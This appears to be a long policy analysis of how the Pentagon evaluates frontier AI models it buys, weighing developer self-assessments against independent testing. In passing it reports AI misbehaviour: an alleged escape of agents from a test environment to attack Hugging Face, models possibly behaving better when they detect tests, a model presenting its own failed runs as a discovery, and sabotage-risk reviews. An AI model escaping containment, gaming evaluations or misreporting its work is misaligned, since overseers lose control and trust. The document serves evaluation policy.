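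DefenseScoop, a news site, described OpenAI's award as an "other transaction" agreement for prototypes. Such agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most government contracts. Poulson, who writes a newsletter on military technology, notes that this exempts them from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending database.

### What the companies agreed to do

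The Intercept, another news site, sued for documents that show more of the terms. Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. All four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", to brief the military on how well their models perform, and to forecast the risks of future models. In return, the Pentagon could give them benchmark datasets, which are sets of test problems for military uses.

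Both sides have good reasons for this exchange. A company usually knows more than anyone else about what its next model can do, and it needs examples of military work to improve the model's performance on that work. But a company that has the test problems can tune its model to them, which makes a high score on those problems less informative. The forecasts also come from the seller. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, called this a conflict of interest and said the companies had so far given little evidence for their forecasts.

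In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to put the models on classified networks. Anthropic refused to sign unless the contract prohibited domestic spying and autonomous weapons, and in March Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" and banned its services. A federal district judge ruled against the Pentagon in August, but an appeals court upheld the blacklisting on September 25, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

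Other companies accepted the Pentagon's terms. In a July letter to the department, Warren (2026) listed eight that had agreed by May 1 to deploy their technology on classified systems: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and a startup called Reflection. Some are better known for chips or cloud computing than for frontier models. Google's agreement reportedly gives it no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*.

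For unclassified work, the Pentagon runs an online portal called GenAI.mil. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and 1.3 million people used it in the first five months. The department added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Officials don't want to use the portal's models for combat, but the military has used other frontier models that way. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in bombing Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban.

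### From OpenAI to military users

ChatGPT Mil, the version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, shows how testing is divided. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that work on it began in February. In June an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July, but it wasn't ready until the end of August. In the table, "unknown" means the public accounts of the launch don't cover the point, though somebody may have done the work.

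| Organization | What it checks | Access | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its models' capabilities and safety | Everything, including the model's weights | OpenAI, and the public when OpenAI publishes them |
| Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Risks such as misuse in chemistry; any test of ChatGPT Mil is unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Defense Information Systems Agency and National Security Agency | The security of the computing environment | The environment that runs the model | Unknown outside the government |
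| The Pentagon's AI office | Opportunities and risks in military uses, by its own account | Unknown | Unknown |
| The commands that use it | Whether staff follow the rules on data; any trial of the model's work is unknown | The ordinary user's version | Unknown |
| The Director's office | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that largely determine how it behaves. OpenAI can examine them directly, while an outsider without access to them mostly has to send the model requests and study its answers.

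OpenAI's tests of its commercial models may not fully apply to ChatGPT Mil. A defense official told Nextgov that engineers had built it to be separate from the commercial model, with additional security functions. Even small changes to a model's setup can affect its behavior. Khlaaf attributed Grok's praise of Adolf Hitler in 2025 to xAI's revision of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives its model. A test run before that revision could have missed the problem.

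The Commerce Department's center works with companies on ways to test AI. In October 2026 Scale AI, which supplies AI data and tests, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with "CAISSI", apparently the center under a new name. The benchmark should help government agencies judge a model's risks in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The results are useful for judging misuse, but a Navy planner would learn little from them about whether ChatGPT can reconcile two supply lists.

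The best-documented government tests are about security. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment where the model runs. The National Security Agency then looks for ways that attackers might break in or the model might escape, a former defense official who had been involved in such tests told Nextgov. The official called the process "arduous". Officials also prepare for the model's everyday work by compiling the data it will use and anticipating what users may ask.

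The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, announced that ChatGPT Mil had accreditation at Impact Level 5, the highest level for environments that hold sensitive but unclassified data. The accreditation is good evidence that the system protects the data, but it doesn't show that the model's answers are right.

The services then decide how their people can use the portal. The Navy acted early, making GenAI.mil its required platform for this kind of AI work in January and telling its commands to move to it by April 30 (Military Times, 2026). Users can enter controlled unclassified information but not personal or health data. These rules limit the damage from a leak and apply regardless of how well a particular model performs.

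Neither the Pentagon's announcement nor Nextgov's account of the tests mentions the Director's office. The Director can approve test plans only for major programs, and a prototype agreement with a $200 million ceiling doesn't obviously count as one, even if millions of people can use the result.

An invented example shows what this division of work could miss. An OpenAI official suggested, among other uses, that ChatGPT Mil could reconcile supply and maintenance updates. Suppose a supply office gives it maintenance reports that call for 500 spare parts, and the model leaves 10 of them off the order. A busy clerk notices six of the omissions, so the unit doesn't get four parts it needs. The environment was secure throughout, and the model may have an excellent score on OpenAI's general tests of reading long documents. To find the four missing parts, testers would have to watch ordinary clerks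 use the model and compare their orders with a correct list. They would also need to see how the same clerks did without the model, because they might have missed 20 parts.

OpenAI may not learn about such mistakes on its own. The company says data on GenAI.mil stays in the government's environment and isn't used to train its models. This protects military information, but the department then has to collect the errors and decide whether to report them.

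### Do the Pentagon's testing rules cover a chatbot?

The department's 2024 instruction on operational testing has a companion manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Such rules apply more clearly to a drone that recognizes targets than to a general-purpose model bought as a service. Testers can build a trial around the drone's mission, typical operator and likely enemy. ChatGPT Mil is open to more than three million people, who may use it for tasks as different as travel forms and disaster plans. It is also unclear how far the rules for acquisition programs extend to a service that grew out of a prototype agreement.

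A stricter policy applies when AI becomes part of a weapon. Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to *The NDAA*, an Institute for Law & AI analysis (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military uses it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews for an urgent military need, but the 2026 defense act then requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days and explain why.

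OpenAI's agreement for classified networks refers to this directive. The company's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause requiring "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" in realistic environments before any use of AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems is deployed. This is close to an operational test, but the requirement seems to apply only when somebody puts the model into such a system. If an analyst asks a chatbot to rank possible targets and passes the list to an officer, the chatbot may not count as part of the weapon, even though a mistake in the ranking could get people killed.

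The same agreement gives OpenAI a continuing role in oversight. The company provides the model only through the cloud, runs its own safety software and has engineers with security clearances working with the government. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, which include mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. OpenAI is independent of the military, so its oversight is valuable if the concern is military misuse, but the arrangement doesn't give the military a check on the model by anyone independent of OpenAI.

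In a memorandum on June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. He also gave the department 120 days to revise its buying procedures so that it could bring in the most advanced models quickly.

### The assessments due by 2028

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to assess its AI models, but does not require it to do so soon. Section 1533 of the 2026 defense act requires a team from across the department to write a standard framework covering performance, testing, documentation, security and ethical principles. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025).

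The framework is due by June 1, 2027, and the Secretary must finish assessing all "major" AI systems by January 1, 2028. By then Gemini will have been on GenAI.mil for more than two years and ChatGPT Mil for 16 months. The law doesn't stop the military from using a model in the meantime. Basumallik and colleagues point out that companies release new frontier models many times a year, so the department may replace some of today's models before anyone assesses them.

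An AI system counts as major if it meets three conditions:

- It is part of an important information system or materially affects one. The law covers systems that the government rates as high-impact and those whose compromise would do serious harm.
- At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
- It supports military operations, training or planning, or the department's other functions, such as administration.

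ChatGPT Mil almost certainly meets the second and third conditions and probably the first. A model that helps 40 analysts choose targets would not count as major, however serious its mistakes. Basumallik and colleagues similarly object that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. The framework could still apply to small systems, because the team must write it for AI models the department already uses, but the deadline for assessments covers only major ones.

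The law also leaves open how independent the assessments will be. The head of the AI office, which made the 2025 agreements, leads the team, and its members include the military departments' senior buying officials and the under secretary for research and engineering. In 1971 Packard similarly put his new test office under the official in charge of developing weapons. The law doesn't name the Director or the services' operational test agencies as members, though the Secretary can add them. The AI office has the technical staff and knows the contracts, so it would be strange to leave it out, but its leader may have to report that the office bought a poor model.

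The framework must include a way to use assessments from other agencies, which could give the Commerce Department's center a regular role. It must also require documentation of how a model was developed. The law doesn't specify how much weight the team can give a company's own tests. The Secretary must brief the congressional defense committees on progress after the work for each deadline is complete, but the law doesn't require the department to give them the full results or publish anything.

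### Untested or unreported?

In August 2025 DefenseScoop asked the AI office whether it had vetted the four companies' models before making the awards. According to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, a defense official replied that the department would assess the models' opportunities and risks in military uses as part of the prototyping work. The official added that the department would follow security policies and was "exercising risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle" to protect its people, data and mission, but declined to say more.

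Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought this was a missed opportunity. He wished the official had simply said that the department was working with the companies on testing. In his view, confidence in a model has to come from both the companies' own results and the government's ability to run tests itself.

Khlaaf went further, arguing that the department clearly hadn't assessed the models appropriately because proper evaluations take much longer than it had spent on the awards. Her suspicion was reasonable but unproven, since the agreements were for prototypes, which the department could have tested later. The possibility of later testing became a weaker defense once more than a million people were using GenAI.mil.

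OpenAI, Google and xAI didn't answer DefenseScoop's questions. An Anthropic official gave no details of tests for the department, but mentioned "rigorous safety testing", good results on public leaderboards and an international certification for managing AI responsibly. The certification covers how the company runs its work, so it doesn't measure how often Claude would mislead an intelligence analyst. The official also said that Anthropic doesn't share its model weights.

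The contracts are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's February 2026 amendment has a section on "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, though the two companies' agreements on classified networks, which The Intercept was still waiting for, might have one.

It can even be hard to tell which contract terms are in force. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reported on a contract document that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version, then told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI says it was an early draft and that it rejected the wording. An evaluator would need to know which terms apply to judge whether a refusal counts as a success or a failure.

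The government tested the security of ChatGPT Mil for months, and the AI office promised to assess frontier models in military uses. But the public accounts don't describe a trial in which ordinary users did realistic work while independent testers recorded the mistakes. The AI office or a command may have held one without announcing it, and secrecy would be understandable if the results revealed weaknesses an enemy could exploit. However, Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 memo that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which makes it less safe to assume that extensive tests took place in private.

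Congress is considering ways to learn more. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the department, along with a framework for deploying models rapidly. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October bill that would have the Secretary create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

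## Does the weapons record argue against relying on AI developers' self-assessments?

When the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier AI companies in 2025, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected, partly because the department had just cut the Director's staff. She thought it wanted to adopt AI without "the rigorous processes that have existed since the 1980s". War on the Rocks (2025), a defense publication, also linked the cuts to AI and warned that troops might learn too late that "AI guidance fails under enemy jamming".

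Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, recommends adopting the Pentagon's two kinds of testing, developmental and operational. Developmental testers would check in a controlled setting whether a model lies or tries to copy itself out of its environment. They would also check whether people could still contain the model if such behavior went undetected. Operational testers would then repeat both checks under realistic conditions. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the recommendation.

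Spelled out in full, the argument from weapons to AI has five steps:

1. A company that profits from a sale has reason to choose tests that flatter its product.
2. Passing the builder's tests doesn't show that a product will work in the field.
3. Officials who have committed themselves to buying the product also discount bad news.
4. Contract terms and the company's reputation don't correct this.
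5. The buyer therefore needs a judge independent of both the company and those officials.

Outright rejections of the comparison are harder to find. Jones (2025) comes close in *After DOT&E*, welcoming the reorganization of the Director's office as a way to reduce bureaucratic friction. But someone could want a smaller office and still distrust a seller's tests. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), makes the more technical objection that machine-learning systems keep changing, so testers can't settle on one fixed configuration as they would for a missile. USD(R&E) still wants independent evidence, so its objection is to copying the methods of weapons testing.

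### Do developers choose favorable tests?

The weapons record offers less evidence against relying on AI developers' self-assessments than one might expect, and the evidence from AI itself is better. The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel thought contractors carried out their technical tests faithfully, and it was a government committee that arranged for Colt to test the M16 with unrepresentative ammunition.

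In April 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own benchmarks, it was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). The table compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models it appeared to match in DeepSeek's results.

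| Benchmark | Task | In DeepSeek's report? | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Solve abstract puzzles | No | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench | Rewrite software in another programming language | No | 44% | 60% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking challenges | No | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% |

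CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, so the company had reported that result accurately. A buyer could still have drawn the wrong conclusion from it, because CAISI estimated that Opus 4.6 overall had about three times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. If Opus had a 60 percent chance of solving a task, for example, DeepSeek would have about a 33 percent chance. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which kept it from picking the ones where DeepSeek did badly.

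The eight-month figure depends on CAISI's decision to give five fields equal weight. DeepSeek V4 was roughly level with Opus 4.6 in science and slightly ahead in mathematics, so a buyer who wanted a model only for mathematics would have found DeepSeek's own assessment about right. CAISI also belongs to a government that is competing with China, and outsiders can't check its private tests.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a similar case. Z.ai, another Chinese company, rated its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's benchmark scores and agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best coding model whose weights anyone could download. But GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8.

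Z.ai published no results on the model's hacking ability, its safeguards, or its resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. CAISI found that the model never refused in ten tests that asked it to help develop software attacks, but also that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried worked, a result Z.ai could have advertised. A gap in a developer's report is therefore a reason to run the missing test, not evidence that the model would fail it.

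### Developers know their models best

American companies choose flattering results too, but sometimes they have a good technical reason. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model keep only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9 percent, and cost less to run, with software that used OpenAI's features for preserving the model's reasoning and condensing long histories.

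OpenAI used the higher score to announce that artificial general intelligence had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize published both scores the same day and said it was not claiming that Astra was generally intelligent.

OpenAI had already made a reasonable case for the second setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which concerns an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the history got long. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

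According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepted such settings as long as every customer could use them and testers reported them clearly. CAISI also relied on a developer's knowledge when it used a prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests. Without that prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower.

An independent tester who ignores the developer's advice can therefore underrate a model, and a buyer could then choose a worse one. But neither of Astra's scores is necessarily relevant to the Pentagon, because ChatGPT Mil has its own setup.

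### Test scores and real work

The Sergeant York gun met most of its specifications but couldn't protect the troops. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran the closest thing to an operational test of recent AI models when it tried to automate its own staff's work.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in October, when Epoch gave six models tasks such as designing a graphic or planning a research project and judged the output by the standards it applies to employees. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission.

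In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and gave them so little room to answer that 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models, and a hurried reader could easily have believed it.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. But on Epoch's actual work, graded by hand, Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable scored 17 points higher. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better work by humans, which is evidence against relying on a model to check its own work.

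These results show that two models with the same benchmark score can perform very differently on a particular job. They don't show that OpenAI misreported anything, because the index is Epoch's own. The comparison is also small, with only 11 tasks in the October round, all from one organization. Epoch had dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, which makes the average on the remaining tasks worse than the models' full record.

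A larger test supports the same conclusion. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects when the index first came out and about 16 percent by July 2026. That is fast progress, but models that scored about as well as a human expert on an exam were still failing most of the projects.

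Neither test included an enemy or tired conscripts. Military work could widen the gap between test scores and actual performance, or narrow it if most of that work is routine paperwork.

### Do the Pentagon's buyers discount bad news about AI?

The Navy's own testers warned for years that the F/A-18 wasn't ready, but officials kept approving more aircraft. This lesson applies to AI whether or not software resembles a fighter, because the buyer is the same department.

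There is no public case of Pentagon officials buying a frontier model after seeing it do badly in an operational test, and there could hardly be one when no tests are published. Hegseth's instruction to put speed ahead of concerns about "imperfect alignment" shows that officials are under pressure to move quickly, but not that they have ignored a particular result.

The department may also be less attached to any one model than the Army was to the Sergeant York. It has agreements with several companies and was willing to ban Anthropic in a dispute over contract terms. But that doesn't show that it would drop a popular model for doing badly in a test.

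In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's first AI center, said the department "is not well postured yet" to test AI. He also said that nobody in the world is better at testing than the American military services. If he's right, the Pentagon has people who could find the flaws in AI systems. The F/A-18's history suggests that acting on what they find may be harder.

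### Contracts, customers and reputation

The C-5A contract was meant to make Lockheed pay for its mistakes, but the government couldn't enforce it when it needed to. Outsiders can't judge whether the Pentagon's AI contracts work better, because the government has redacted so much of them.

Concern for their reputation ought to restrain AI developers more than it restrained weapons contractors. Lockheed built the C-5A for one customer, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell to millions who would notice if a model stopped working properly. Some good evidence supports this argument. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage (METR, 2026). METR agreed, but would have been less confident if the model hadn't already had weeks of public use without a major incident, and no weapon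 is used that much before its first war.

But customers mostly catch visible failures, such as code that won't run. A planner who gets a plausible but wrong summary of an enemy's supply lines may never find out, and commercial customers don't ask for such summaries.

Customers also can't see what happens inside a company before a release. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI and accused it of deceptive safety claims, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it.

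California also alleges that OpenAI assured the public it kept such tests under strict control, and later admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A court may reject some of these claims. If they are accurate, OpenAI's concern for its reputation didn't make its public assurances reliable.

Reputation can also encourage candor. In 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its own models might commit sabotage, which it called "very low but not negligible". It gave METR drafts of the report, including an unredacted one, and METR published a review (METR 2025). A company that cared only about its next sale would be unlikely to volunteer such a report, though admitting a small risk may also make it look responsible.

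Anthropic has since allowed harsher reviews. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that AI automating research was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought too small and too crudely worded to show much. The company had also counted a missing answer as a "no". In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another of the company's arguments. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review and did neither.

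Anthropic's openness had limits, however. In its public report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a lot, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement may well have been true, but it gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to two.

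### Would an independent judge do better?

The Army might have bought many Javelin missiles with bad wiring if the Director hadn't insisted on an earlier test. Outside testers have made similar, if less dramatic, contributions with AI. CAISI tested safeguards that Z.ai hadn't reported on. In March, METR noticed minor misbehavior by Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. METR also worried that the model might recognize when it was in a test and behave better. Outside testers would face this problem too, so independence alone can't solve it.

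Critics of outside testing can fairly complain that it is often slow or shallow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, assessed the models Anthropic had on July 15, almost four months earlier. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. A warning that arrives four months late is much less useful. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report and called their October review "relatively lightweight".

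Giving an outside evaluator better access doesn't guarantee that anyone else can check its findings. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern. But readers of the public version would have to trust METR's judgment much as they might otherwise have trusted Anthropic's.

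Outside testing can also be quick. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release. Being able to download the model's weights and run it on its own servers helped CAISI. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that it would be "a big deal" if companies gave the government raw weights, because the government could then do much more than with ordinary access. Some testing is possible without the weights. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that had some safeguards turned off and aren't available to the public.

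An independent judge also needs a good test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks and could verify only one. Three were flawed, and the other four came with too little information for Epoch to judge them. A careful self-assessment could easily be more informative than a flawed benchmark run by an outsider.

### Discounting a self-assessment without rejecting it

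The gap between passing a test and doing the job is the part of the weapons argument that applies best to AI, because such a gap can exist even when everyone is honest. Even if every AI company were scrupulous, the Pentagon would still need to see its own clerks and analysts use the models.

The claim that sellers choose favorable tests also applies to AI, but the clearest examples come from two Chinese companies eager to show that they had caught up, so we can't infer from them how common the practice is. The claim about committed buyers is supported by a long history in the Defense Department, but there is no public AI case yet. The claim that reputation doesn't help is the weakest, because public use exposes many faults. An independent judge is most needed where public use wouldn't expose them, as in classified work.

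The weapons record supports a fairly strong conclusion about what the Pentagon should add and a weaker one about what it should ignore. METR's May review is a good example to follow. METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the company on that evidence alone. It still accepted the company's conclusion because its own tests and the model's public record supported it.

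A developer's published claims deserve different amounts of trust, just as the radar company's trials did. DeepSeek's score on science questions was credible, but the impression that its model was only two months behind was not. Bad news from a developer also deserves more trust than good news. If OpenAI reported that ChatGPT often dropped items from long lists, the Pentagon could warn its supply offices immediately. But if the report said this almost never happened, someone should still check ChatGPT's spare-parts lists for missing items.

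## Where does the comparison with weapons break down?

Congress designed the Director's job around weapons, which seldom change as fast as AI models can. If testers spent October checking ChatGPT Mil's spare-parts lists for missing items and OpenAI replaced the model in November, the results would apply to a model that no supply office used. The 1983 system also depends on other conditions that hold for a radar but not for a chatbot.

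### The tested model may already be gone

Under section 4171 of the U.S. Code, the Director must report whether "the items or components actually tested" are effective and suitable for combat. For the hypothetical air-defense radar, that finding also applies to the other 588 sets because the factory builds them to the same design. An AI model is much easier to change than a radar design. Its developer can retrain it, rewrite its system prompt or adjust the software that screens requests, and users may not notice.

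In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January, Hegseth told the AI office to get the latest models to the military within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a main criterion for choosing future models. A field trial that takes two weeks to run and two more to analyze would use up nearly all of that time, even if the testers planned it before the release.

However, weapons also change. The Army changed the Javelin missile's design between tests, and weapons software now gets updates throughout its life. In a presentation, the Director's office listed testing "weapon systems built to change over time" among its goals (DOT&E, 2024). The assumption that the weapon being tested stays the same was therefore already weakening before the Pentagon bought chatbots.

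The Director's office had also worked out much of a solution. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational tests of AI, tells programs to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after a system enters service. Testers must keep track of versions, watch for changes in performance, and support going back to an earlier version if a new one causes trouble. For a chatbot, testers could run a fixed set of old tasks on every update and save field trials for larger changes. But a revised system prompt may have been enough to make Grok praise Hitler, so it would be hard to tell which changes are large.

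But the manual doesn't apply to generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. It focuses on simpler systems and says it will be updated when test procedures for more advanced ones "mature". The Pentagon's most relevant instructions therefore don't cover ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, which are all generative AI.

### No factory to hold back

The Director has the most influence just before full-rate production, when, for example, the Army owns a dozen radars and wants hundreds more. A commercial AI model has no equivalent moment, because by the time the Pentagon considers buying it, the developer has finished training it and is usually selling it to the public. The developer can then give it to another million people by adding accounts and computing capacity, without needing a factory.

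The department could limit access instead. It might give the model to 500 clerks first and add users only after a good test result, or require separate approval before analysts use it to choose targets. This would work much like low-rate initial production, except that withdrawing a bad model is quicker than repairing a dozen radars.

A limit like this needs legal force. The January memo from the Department of War says officials must eliminate "blockers" to rapid fielding, including in testing and certification, and it creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not in statute. The board can't waive section 4171, but it could waive a limit on access that existed only in department policy.

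The limit would also have to come early, because a widely used model can be hard to drop even if the Pentagon has not paid for a factory. The Department of War says people using GenAI.mil deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents, which carry out tasks for them, in the platform's first six months. An office that has reorganized its work around 20 of these agents will be reluctant to give up the model behind them.

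### What counts as doing the job?

An air-defense radar has one main job, which is to give a missile crew an accurate track in time to fire. People can still disagree about how effective a weapon with a single mission is, but both sides in the dispute over the Sergeant York agreed that the gun was supposed to stop aircraft.

The January memo calls for AI agents to do office work and to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (finding and striking targets). A single effectiveness score for all these uses could be badly misleading. Suppose 95 percent of requests are office work, where the model makes a serious mistake 2 percent of the time, and 5 percent are about targets, where it makes one 20 percent of the time. Its overall error rate is 2.9 percent, which looks fine for office work but greatly understates the error rate for targets.

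The Department of Defense manual has a good method for simpler AI, such as software that identifies vehicles in photographs. Testers keep a set of examples that the developer never sees, run the software on them and count the correct answers. This method is harder to apply to a supply plan or an intelligence summary, where several answers may be acceptable and two experienced officers may disagree about which is best.

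Testers can avoid much of the problem by judging particular uses of a model. They could pick the most common tasks and the ones where a mistake would do the most harm, then compare how well people do them with and without the model. Most uses would remain untested, but weapons testers also have to choose which scenarios to test. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible".

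The Pentagon may instead rely on popularity. Under the January memo, funding for AI projects will depend mainly on how much people use them and how much they help the mission. Good measurements of how much they help the mission could come close to an operational test. Usage is a poor substitute, because a clerk may happily use a tool that saves an hour a day without noticing that it leaves some parts off an order.

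### One customer among many

Ford built the Sergeant York for the Army, which could ask for almost any contract terms. OpenAI and its competitors built their models mainly for other customers and could do without the Pentagon's approval.

Testers usually learn more if they can examine how a model was made. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, a 2024 article in a journal for testers, argues that many methods from AI research don't work well for defense programs because one organization builds the system and another tests it. The Pentagon's AI manual tells testers to use the contract to get the training data and the model's weights (its trained parameters). A commercial developer has good reason to refuse, since a competitor or foreign government that stole the weights could run the model itself.

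The Pentagon does have some leverage, because several companies sell similar models. Hegseth's memo required AI contracts to allow "any lawful use" of the models, and the dispute with Anthropic showed that the department was willing to insist on its terms. If it can bargain that hard over how it uses a model, it can probably bargain over how its testers examine one. But the memo's two main criteria for choosing models are how quickly updates arrive and whether answers are objective, and it doesn't mention access for testers.

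The Pentagon could remove much of this difference by making access a condition of sale. This would fail if the company with the best model refused, because the Pentagon would then have to choose between that model and a worse one that it could examine.

### Buying a service

A chatbot that reconciles supply lists isn't a weapon, so the requirement to finish an initial operational test doesn't cover it. The law that created the Director's office, 10 U.S.C. § 139, defines operational testing a little more broadly, as field testing of "weapons, equipment, or munitions" or their key components. A model that guides a missile would probably count as a key component. It's harder to call a model equipment if the Pentagon doesn't own it and pays a monthly fee to use it on a company's computers.

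The Director could try to designate the purchase as a major program, but a subscription may not count as a program. Even if the designation worked, the Director would gain control over the test plan but not the power to hold back production.

The Department of Defense has already dealt with part of this problem in *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), its general rules for operational testing, which cover "systems and services". But the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive those rules too, so a lasting fix would require Congress to add services to the statute.

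Congress would also need a new way to decide which purchases matter. Price works fairly well for weapons because the most important ones tend to be expensive, but a cheap subscription can give three million people access to a model. The law on AI assessments due by 2028 partly deals with this by considering the number of users.

### When the vendor runs the model

For the radar, the exception for contractors who support a weapon in combat might let a few technicians into the test. But a company that hosts an AI model also operates and maintains it, in peace and in war, so the exception could cover almost everything its engineers do during the test. (The ban on contractors doesn't reach a chatbot bought as a service now, but Congress could easily copy both the ban and its exception into a law on AI.)

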